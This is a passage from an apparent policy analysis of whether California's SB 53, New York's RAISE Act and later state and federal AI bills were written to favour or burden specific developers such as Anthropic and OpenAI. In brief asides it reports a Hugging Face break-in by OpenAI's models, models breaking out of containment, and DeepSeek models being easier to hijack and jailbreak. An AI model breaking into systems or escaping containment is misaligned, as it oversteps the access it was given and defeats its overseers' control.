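Brookings notes a concern that companies might stay just below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. A cluster of models around 9 × 10^25 would suggest that they were doing this. Anthropic reported that many of its models used considerably less than 10^26, which does not fit that pattern well. Efficiency and cost more likely explain their size.

### Exemptions

None of SB 53's exemptions fits only one known developer. The revenue threshold is the most important to check, because the legislature changed it late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The increase would be suspicious if it exempted only one company, as the Northrop Grumman amendment did in Maryland, but no developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was known to have revenue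 between the two figures. OpenAI's revenue was far above $500 million. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, so X's revenue would count towards its total.

The higher threshold would help any start-up that trained a frontier model before it had many customers. New York's exemption for academic research at universities is also general, and no university is known to have spent $140 million on one training run.

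The September amendments also dropped duties that would have applied to some models below the computation threshold. That helped every developer with smaller models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Other exclusions, such as the one for information that people can easily find elsewhere, are available to every covered company.

A gap in the counting rule may matter more than any of these exemptions. SB 53 does not mention the computation a developer uses when it runs one model to produce training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised this problem about such laws in general. Developers call the method distillation when a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A company could put most of its computation into a large internal model and sell smaller ones below the threshold. The internal model would still bring the company under the law, but the company might not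 have to issue release reports for the smaller models. Several companies use this method, so the gap doesn't point to one beneficiary.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories slow down at agreed limits. According to the LessWrong thread, McCandlish clarified that the count included reinforcement learning, so it appears to follow SB 53's method.

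The law could still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure, because "most" allows exceptions and one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceed the threshold. The law would also cover Anthropic as soon as it began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26. The heavier duties would then apply, because its revenue is well above $500 million.

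Its duties would still differ from model to model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Claude model above 10^26 | Claude model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework | Required | Not required |
| Publish a report at release, with summaries of risk assessments | Required | Not required |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |

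If Anthropic has neither trained a model above the threshold nor started training one, it has none of these duties. It would then have endorsed a law that regulated some of its rivals but not itself. Even if Anthropic is covered, SB 53 applies to fewer of its models than its public support suggested, which helps the company.

The size of models released after September 2025 is weak evidence of what the legislature meant to do that month, because legislators could not have based the 10^26 threshold on models that did not exist yet. Public evidence at the time also suggested that the law would cover Anthropic and other major laboratories. In March 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories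 to cross the line soon after SB 53 passed, and Brookings already counted Anthropic among the covered companies.

A critic could build a better argument on what Anthropic knew in 2025. It had told Mollick that a leading model was below the 10^26 threshold, and six months later it endorsed a bill that was known to cover only OpenAI and xAI. That would be evidence of the company's motive. To prove the law's purpose, the critic would also have to show that Anthropic shared its private figures with legislators, or persuaded them to keep the threshold at 10^26 for its own benefit. The threshold also exempted every other developer below it, including Anthropic's competitors, so it was a poor way to help one company.

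Anthropic's defenders should be equally careful with later events. The company's request for a threshold of 10^25 shows that by June 2026 it was willing to accept more regulation of its own models, but it does not prove why the company supported 10^26 the year before. McCandlish says that Anthropic had always called 10^26 a starting point. A statement from 2025 saying so would be better evidence than his recollection, though the two could well agree.

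OpenAI has also benefited from the threshold since 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. SB 53 also counts later training, so GPT-5 may still be above the threshold, but a newer model can need less computation than an older one. In a related comparison by Kaplan, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's o3 on a measure of pretraining but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149).

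McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models outside the rules. SB 53 might not have covered the incident anyway, because most of its categories of critical safety incident require physical injury or catastrophic harm. If McCandlish is right, the threshold exempted OpenAI in a case for which California later sued it. That would be an odd result for a threshold designed to burden OpenAI. But nobody in 2025 could have planned for it, so it is no better as evidence of purpose than the benefit to Anthropic.

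### DeepSeek's place below the line

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of SB 53's 10^26 threshold, so the law would not have covered it even with the tenfold reduction that Anthropic proposed. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025 were also below the threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to at least these two risks.

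DeepSeek's position below the computation threshold is stronger evidence about the legislature than Anthropic's later computation, because legislators knew about it before they voted. The business groups that opposed SB 53's revenue threshold had named DeepSeek in their letter. The legislature did not change the computation threshold and left models below it to a possible later law. It knowingly left DeepSeek out, but nobody has produced evidence that California wanted to help a Chinese company against American ones. Falling below a threshold is therefore poor evidence of favouritism, for Anthropic as well as for DeepSeek.

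Michigan's bill, by contrast, sets a floor of $5 million, just below the $5.6 million that DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours would cost at $2 an hour. To cover V3, California would have had to lower its threshold from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^24, a number that no executive order or European law had used. Making that change soon after DeepSeek became famous would have looked much more like tailoring than keeping 10^26 did.

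## What the drafting record shows

Neither President Biden's executive order nor SB 1047 had a $500 million revenue threshold, so the explanation for the one in SB 53 has to come from the California legislature's drafting record. That record also contains the best evidence of which companies asked for changes and which got them.

### What each document can prove

The table ranks the documents by how close they come to the legislature's decision, with the closest first.

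| Document | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the bill, with dates and votes | Exactly what changed, and when | Who wanted the change, and why |
| Committee and floor analyses | The reason that staff gave members just before a vote | Reasons that staff did not know or did not write down |
| Hearing transcripts | What the author told a committee, and what its members asked | The views of legislators who stayed silent or were not there |
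| Letters of support and opposition | What a company wanted, and by what date | Whether anyone acted on the letter |
| Lobbying disclosures | Which companies paid to lobby on a bill | In California, the wording they asked for |
| Signing and veto messages | Why the governor acted | Why the legislature had acted earlier |
| Press releases and interviews after the vote | How sponsors want people to see the law | What they would have said before they knew the result |

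A governor's message is weak evidence of the legislature's intent, but Newsom's veto message is the best evidence of why SB 1047 failed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* quotes his signing statement for SB 53, in which he talks about protecting residents and pressing Washington to set national standards.

Documents near the top can still mislead, because staff reuse old material. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's first floor analysis of the 5 September 2025 text reproduces a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, attacking SB 53's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 1047 had used such a test, but SB 53 used revenue, so anyone who relied on the letter would misunderstand who the bill covered.

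News reports need the same care. San Francisco Public Press wrote that an amendment of 5 September cut the number of deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, but the marked-up bill in the committee's July analysis already includes that change. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Senator Wiener where he got a hundred, and Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said, "We had to pick a number." Legislators sometimes choose numbers without much evidence, so a threshold that lacks a good reason is suspicious only if it also suits somebody.

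### SB 53 in July 2025

The Senate's 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence of how senators viewed the frontier rules, because it came before the main disclosure duties were added. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a dated history of the bill, places that vote on 28 May. The expert group whose advice the rules follow published its final report in June, and Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July. In September, the Senate passed the finished text by 29 to 8, a day after the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7.

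The version of 8 July applied to any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, regardless of revenue. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the bill had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. On 16 July, Wiener agreed to the committee's proposal to cover only developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue.

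The committee said its reason was to protect start-ups. It described $100 million as a threshold "recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, a policy paper that the company had published on 7 July. In it, Anthropic suggested exempting smaller developers and gave two examples of a threshold: yearly revenue "on the order of $100 million", and yearly spending of about $1 billion on research or capital. The company also invited start-ups to say what the thresholds should be.

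This is the clearest link in SB 53's record between a company's proposal and a number in the bill. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic helped decide who would be regulated. But the $100 million revenue threshold did not exempt Anthropic, whose revenue was far higher, and it added no duty for any rival. It could help only a developer that had trained a frontier model while earning less than that, and outsiders knew of no such developer.

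Anthropic's proposal gave revenue and spending as examples of tests, and the committee used only revenue. A spending test could also have covered a laboratory that is funded by investors and has few customers. If Anthropic had wanted to burden that kind of newcomer, the committee left out the test that would have been more useful for doing so.

Other amendments in July made the bill stricter. Developers would have to report an imminent threat to life within 24 hours and disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. From 2030, they would also need a yearly independent audit. The committee compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams, and pointed out that New York's bill and the expert group had both favoured outside checks.

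### The changes of September

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. On 29 August the committee announced its decisions on 261 bills in one sitting. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), a transcript, shows the chair, Buffy Wicks, describing most of the amendments in a few words each. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,200 Bills* (2025), a summary by an association of rural counties, calls these hearings "a notably opaque step" and notes that the committee can amend a bill without its author's consent.

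The next version, dated 2 September, set the revenue threshold at $500 million. The floor analysis of that version no longer mentioned audits. Apart from the figure, it explained the new threshold in the same words the July analysis had used for the old one, as a way to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. That reason would justify either number, so it cannot explain why the legislature raised the threshold fivefold.

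Three days later, Wiener amended the bill again. He removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope and instead required the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature. He also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal models instead of publishing their assessments.

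Because the changes were so large, the bill returned to the privacy committee on 11 September. The committee's new analysis listed 13 amendments made since July and introduced them with the words "To address opposition concerns". This is the most direct statement of purpose in the record, but it is vague because the opponents did not all want the same thing.

The Chamber of Progress had complained that the bill's protocols would burden start-ups, and a higher revenue threshold would reduce that burden. TechNet and two other business groups opposed selecting developers by revenue at all. Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom's tech ties with AI bill*, citing Politico, reported that the lighter duties for developers with revenue below $500 million came partly at the tech industry's request. "The tech industry" could mean start-ups and their investors, who had the most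 to gain from those lighter duties.

Wiener told the hearing that after July he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, also said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had a strong reason to drop duties from the new one to get it signed, whichever companies stood to benefit.

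Mebust gave San Francisco Public Press a fuller list of participants, which included tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, whose members include large AI companies. At least one supporter and one critic of the bill therefore had a chance to influence the text.

The bill moved quickly after that. Legislators suspended procedural rules three times between 5 and 12 September, and the privacy committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Under *Arlington Heights*, departures from normal procedure can be evidence of purpose. But legislators often suspend rules at the end of a session, and here they also held an extra public hearing, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to hide an attack on a company.

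### Whom the changes helped

| Change to SB 53 | Whom it helped |
|---|---|
| July: a revenue line of $100 million | Any frontier developer with less revenue; outsiders knew of none |
| July: yearly audits from 2030 | Future audit firms; it burdened every developer above the line |
| September: the line rises to $500 million | Any frontier developer with revenue between the two figures; outsiders knew of none |
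| September: basic duties for frontier developers below the line | No developer; it burdened small ones that the two previous versions had exempted |
| September: no audits | Every large frontier developer |
| September: no power for the Attorney General to adjust the scope | Mainly well-funded developers close to the computation threshold |
| September: lower fines, fewer reportable incidents, confidential summaries of internal risks | Every company that owed the duties in question |

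Most of the September changes helped the regulated companies as a group. For example, the July version required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final one covers only thefts that lead to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The change made the law less useful as an early warning, and it relaxed the rule equally for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

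The companies did not get everything they wanted. The trade groups asked that developers have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine them. The July version had given developers 30 days for the least serious violations, but the September version removed that period. The duties for smaller frontier developers also went against the general trend. Billen described them at the hearing as new requirements, and they were new compared with the two previous versions.

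The removal of the audits from SB 53 is evidence against one version of the capture claim. The column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* argued that an ambitious company would choose audits, because a fixed cost hurts smaller rivals more. A legislative committee proposed audits for SB 53, but the legislature dropped them to satisfy opponents. No public document identifies whose objections prevailed. If Anthropic or anyone else was counting on audits to weaken its competitors, it did not get them.

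The removal of the Attorney General's power matters more to the question of targeting. The July version let the Attorney General, an elected official, redefine "large developer" every year, after seeing which companies were on each side of the line. The Attorney General could not have included small developers, but could have lowered the computation threshold to bring in a rich company just below it. Removing the power protected such a company and took away the easiest way to aim the law at one. A legislator who wanted to go after a particular developer would have had good reason to keep it.

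### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

The record makes it easier to tell whom SB 1047's drafters had in mind. In June 2024, shortly before members voted, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's subject as AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The committee was telling members that the bill would cover no known model.

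Wiener announced the $100 million training-cost threshold at a public event shortly before he added it to the bill. Under the June version, a new state body could change the computation threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold. This made the cost threshold, which protected small developers, harder to remove than the computation threshold, which measured risk. Transformer reported that Wiener dismissed accusations that large technology companies had drafted the bill.

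In a letter to Wiener dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic requested changes to the bill and offered to support it if he made them.

- The state should act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no safety plan, lied about its plan or failed to follow it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.
- If a catastrophe did happen, the quality of the developer's plan should help to decide whether it had taken reasonable care.
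- The bill should not create a Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office that would oversee developers.
- Operators of large computing clusters should not have to check who their customers were.
- Companies should not have to sell computing and access to models at uniform, published prices.

Wiener accepted some of this in August. He dropped the division and mostly limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. He kept the customer checks, which the privacy committee still listed a year later when it described the vetoed bill. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that tech companies had directed several of the amendments, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted some but not all of Anthropic's proposals.

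Two of the requests could have served Anthropic's own interests. Anthropic rented computing from two of its investors, Amazon and Google, so a ban on special prices might have cost it money. But OpenAI had a similar arrangement with Microsoft. Giving weight to the quality of a safety plan would have favoured a company that already had a detailed one, as Anthropic did. But that rule has an obvious safety reason, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published plans by then.

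The letter is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill and mostly wanted it to require less. Almost every change Anthropic sought would also have reduced its rivals' obligations, so the letter is poor evidence that Anthropic planned to burden them.

### New York's rewrite

New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 set a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The privacy committee in California, which compared the bill with California's own, reported that the New York bill's fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In September, San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood lobbying better than California's.

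Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law uses California's revenue threshold but keeps New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The change from training cost to revenue mattered most for a start-up with rich investors. A company that spent $150 million training a frontier model and earned $50 million a year would have faced the full duties under the version the legislature passed, but faces only the lighter ones under the amended law. Google would have faced the full duties for such a model under either version.

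Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark with California. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said its supporters had defeated last-ditch attempts by "AI oligarchs" to kill it. Both accounts could be true, since a company that fails to kill a strict bill may settle for one that matches a law it already has to follow. Bores was also running for Congress against the opposition of a political group funded by AI investors, so he had a reason to emphasise the investors' role. His remark is about attempts to stop the bill and does not establish who asked for the new revenue threshold or the lower fines.

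### Why a sponsor's words are not the legislature's purpose

The closest thing to a list of targets in SB 53's record is a remark Wiener made at the September hearing. The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked about dangerous developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "say a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

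When Wiener named three of Anthropic's competitors, he was giving examples of large companies in reply to an unexpected question. His omission of Anthropic, whose lobbyist had spoken in support of the bill a few minutes earlier, could look suspicious, but the bill's heavier duties would apply to Anthropic on the same terms once it had a frontier model. The remark proves that Wiener could name companies he expected the law to cover. He expressed no wish to harm them, and in the same exchange he called the bill "very light touch".

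Even a hostile remark from Wiener would have been evidence mainly of his own motives. Twelve members of that committee voted for the bill, then 59 Assembly members and 29 senators, and most didn't explain why. Dixon's questions suggest that members had different worries. She asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, whether criminals would obey it and why the large platforms had taken no position. A member who shared her first concern might have voted for the bill because Wiener had weakened it, which would be nearly the opposite of wanting to punish Google.

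A sponsor can also be wrong about what a bill contains. The floor analysis that reproduced the Chamber of Progress's letter also printed a statement from Wiener that SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust its scope, but the text before members no longer did. Staff corrected this in a later floor analysis, but anyone who took the first statement as evidence of the legislature's purpose would have relied on a provision the legislature had just abandoned.

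After the vote, Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many details of the amendments. When the newspaper asked his staff who had made the individual edits and why, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." If the bill author's office cannot or will not explain the edits, his general statements about start-ups and safety are weak evidence of why each change was made.

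### What happened in private

None of these public documents shows that anyone wrote or amended SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act to harm a named company. They contain nothing equivalent to the apple wine exception in Massachusetts or Emil Michael's memo complaining about Anthropic's statements to the press. They do show companies and their trade groups influencing the bills, mostly to make the duties narrower or lighter.

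The drafting record lacks evidence about the negotiations. When Wiener told Dixon that he could not speak for the large platforms, she replied, "Well, you've met with them." No public minutes record what the companies said at those meetings. California's legislative open-records law exempts members' correspondence and preliminary drafts, so an outsider cannot simply request the marked-up versions that passed between Wiener, the governor's office and the companies.

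This secrecy hides who asked for a change and why. But if a company had secretly persuaded Wiener to add a clause that hurt a competitor, the clause would still appear in the next version of the bill. Nobody has identified a clause in SB 53 that burdens one large developer more than the others without a safety reason.

Requests to leave the text alone are harder to detect than requests to change it. The 10^26 threshold stayed the same in every version of SB 53 from July onwards. The published versions would look the same if Anthropic had privately told Wiener how much computation its models used and asked him to keep the threshold, or if he had kept the number from SB 1047 without discussing it with anyone. Only the private messages could show which happened. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's communications about the bill, which might have included some of those messages, but Encode refused to hand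 them over.

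## What company support and compliance costs show

A company can have several reasons to support a rule that binds it, and each would lead it to behave differently. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, and in 2026 it backed an audit law in Illinois and a stricter proposal in Massachusetts. Critics see this record as a sign that legislators wrote the laws for Anthropic, but other reasons could also explain it.

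| Why a company supports a rule | What it should do | What would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over rivals | Back duties that cost its competitors more than they cost it | It asks for rules that fall hardest on itself |
| Belief in the rule | Take the same position wherever the rule comes up, even at a cost | It settles for a weaker rule when nobody has forced it to |
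| Wish to avoid a worse rule | Back the mildest rule likely to satisfy legislators, and ask other states to copy it | It supports stricter rules than it needs to |

A company can have all three motives at once, and one company's behaviour cannot prove what a legislature meant. But if the wish for an advantage does not explain Anthropic's record well, the charge of favouritism loses one of its main supports. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on some bills and the same side on another, so comparing their positions gives a rough test of that explanation.

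### Illinois

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a developer with a public safety plan would not have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would have covered cases in which a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon.

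OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It also wanted state laws to fit with a future federal system. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* quotes the company's argument that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". Two legal scholars criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for harm from a highly dangerous activity does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

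SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, so OpenAI's support is poor evidence that it wanted an advantage over its rival. A wish to avoid a worse rule explains the support better, if ordinary negligence law counts as the worse rule.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition looks sincere. But experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic announced its opposition about a week after the press reported OpenAI's support. A company loses little by opposing an unpopular bill that will probably fail, and it gains good publicity.

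The bill that Anthropic preferred, SB 3261, required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents. It also made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Anthropic's terms required Claude's users to be at least 18, while OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT from the age of 13. Liability for harm to children would therefore probably have cost OpenAI more. Such a rule also has an obvious safety purpose, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic supported the bill out of belief or for competitive advantage.

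Legislators passed SB 315, the audit law, as the state's frontier law instead of either bill. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout. The trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

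Anthropic had some influence on the text, which was amended to address concerns from the company, Senate Republicans, the nonprofit Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. These amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Others delayed the law's start and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Greenberg Traurig describes the auditor qualifications as expertise in frontier safety and freedom from financial conflicts. Any large developer can hire an auditor who has both, so the requirement probably gives little advantage to a company whose existing evaluators already meet it.

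When two rivals support the same rule, it cannot give each of them an advantage over the other. Anthropic and OpenAI might both gain against Meta or xAI, but a yearly audit is a small expense for companies of that size. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing of the Illinois law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That shows it was pleased with the result, but it would be pleased under any of the three explanations. OpenAI's reason became clearer over the summer, when it said Massachusetts should use the Illinois law as a model.

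### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal would have outsiders judge both how dangerous a model is and whether its developer has followed its own rules. Under the amendment the state Senate adopted in July, a large frontier developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any materially more capable internal models. The developer would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. Independent evaluators would publish their own assessment at least every 120 days, including any disagreement with the developer.

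Anthropic praised the proposal as the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Google and OpenAI were on the other side. Google is an investor in Anthropic and would share in its gains, so its position counts against the idea that money explains every endorsement.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mainly that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear, and that all states should follow the Illinois law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan that an Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, whereas the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI made the same case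 in letters to legislators in August and warned against "fragmented oversight".

The warning about delay is plausible but not certain. The amendment does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Delay would have to come from evaluators taking up staff time or from a developer's reluctance to release a model that evaluators were about to criticise in public, and the Senate may have wanted the second kind of delay.

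The objection about inconsistency is weaker for two states than it would be for twenty. Massachusetts would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, so one auditor could do most of the work for both. The evaluations would add to what Illinois requires without contradicting it. But if many states required separate evaluations on different schedules, developers would repeat much the same work for each.

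OpenAI supported an audit in Illinois and then cited that audit as a reason to go no further. The wish to avoid a worse rule explains this well. But a sincere belief that yearly audits are enough would have led OpenAI to the same position, so this does not show that it was insincere.

Anthropic's support is harder to explain as a way to avoid something worse, because no stricter state proposal threatened it. Belief in the law explains it better. Competitive advantage could also explain it, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it may have fewer models to evaluate than OpenAI. But Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. It would not have done so if it wanted only to burden its rivals.

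The Senate's vote is weak evidence of why the AI proposal passed, because the proposal was part of a larger package. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) describes a bill that would also allow two-family homes on all residential lots, cap the resale price of concert tickets, and let towns bring back happy hour. A senator could have voted for the bill because of these other measures, without having an opinion on OpenAI.

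The proposal had not become law by early December. In mid-November, a committee of six legislators from the two chambers was still negotiating over the package, and it had until 5 January 2027 to agree on a compromise and put it to a vote, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). A reporter who covers the legislature told NEPM that the public had little sense of where the talks stood. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported that neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the week of 23 November.

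More evidence about the companies' lobbying may appear later. On 3 November Massachusetts voters approved a measure that extends the state's public records law to the legislature and the governor's office. If it takes effect as written, outsiders may be able to request the kind of correspondence that California keeps secret.

### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluations of frontier models and overrode the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Safety advocates who usually side with Anthropic attacked it.

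Their main complaint was about the power to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model itself and would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

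The evaluators were another weak point. They would register with the department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Developers often accept a rule more easily when they can choose who enforces it, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell them the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Bullock judged the bill less harshly than most, calling it "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic credit for proposing one at all. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, which quotes him at length, he says the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. He also suggested that someone who cared about safety might weaken the emergency powers because a president who disliked a particular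 AI company could easily abuse them.

Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said the draft put the company's published policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse and said the draft took its definition of catastrophe from California law. He also said it went further than earlier proposals, for example by letting a court halt a company's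 internal use of a dangerous model and by requiring a developer to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

Cimino agreed to rewrite the clause about state laws so that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring developers can shut a model down. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law. Its first draft was hard to reconcile with that position because it would have overridden state laws in return for federal powers that its own allies considered weak.

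Of the three explanations, the wish to avoid a worse rule fits this episode best, with the government as the threat. Advantage over rivals fits poorly because OpenAI, Google and Meta would all have had the same protection in court. OpenAI would also have gained the single national standard it had been asking for. In September, it too endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

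Sincere belief explains Anthropic's conduct less well here than it did in Massachusetts. Anthropic could have endorsed the FRONTIER Act as it stood, but instead circulated an alternative with weaker enforcement. Its defenders can say that a weaker bill with a chance of passing is better than a strong one that fails. But Anthropic supported the strictest state proposal in July, and by September was circulating a draft that would have overridden the frontier laws three states had already passed. Neither self-interest nor sincere belief alone explains both positions.

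### What compliance costs

If one of these laws had been designed to hurt a rival, the rival's compliance costs should be large enough to matter. Developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance, so most figures are estimates.

In 2025 Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several AI models how much work New York's RAISE Act would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. These estimates are rough because the models had no access to any company's accounts, and the governor later had the act rewritten to resemble SB 53. Even the highest estimate is less than a year's work for two full-time employees.

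At an assumed $300 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $843,000. The table compares this with the cost of the Massachusetts evaluations, assuming a developer commissions three a year at $2 million each.

| Duty | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, highest first-year estimate | $843,000 | 0.17% | 0.004% |
| Three outside evaluations | $6 million | 1.2% | 0.03% |

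Neither duty would endanger the smaller company. But if an evaluation really cost ten times as much, the smaller company would have to spend 12 per cent of its revenue, which could drive it out of the frontier business, while the larger one would spend 0.3 per cent.

Delay could cost a large company far more than fees. If a new model would raise the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year by 5 per cent, or $1 billion a year, each week of delay would cost it about $19 million in revenue, more than three years of the assumed evaluation fees. OpenAI's emphasis on slower releases makes sense on these figures. A critic looking for a hidden advantage should ask whose releases a law would delay, and for how long.

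Political spending is another hint of what companies fear. Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the 2026 midterm elections and later took back $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. The original sum would have paid for more than ten years of the assumed evaluations, so Meta was probably more worried about stricter future laws or limits on open models than about the price of an audit.

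### Who already did the work

A rule that copies one company's practice costs that company the least to follow. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gives Anthropic as an example under SB 53, since it already published detailed risk assessments. She contrasts it with xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing and so had more work to do to comply.

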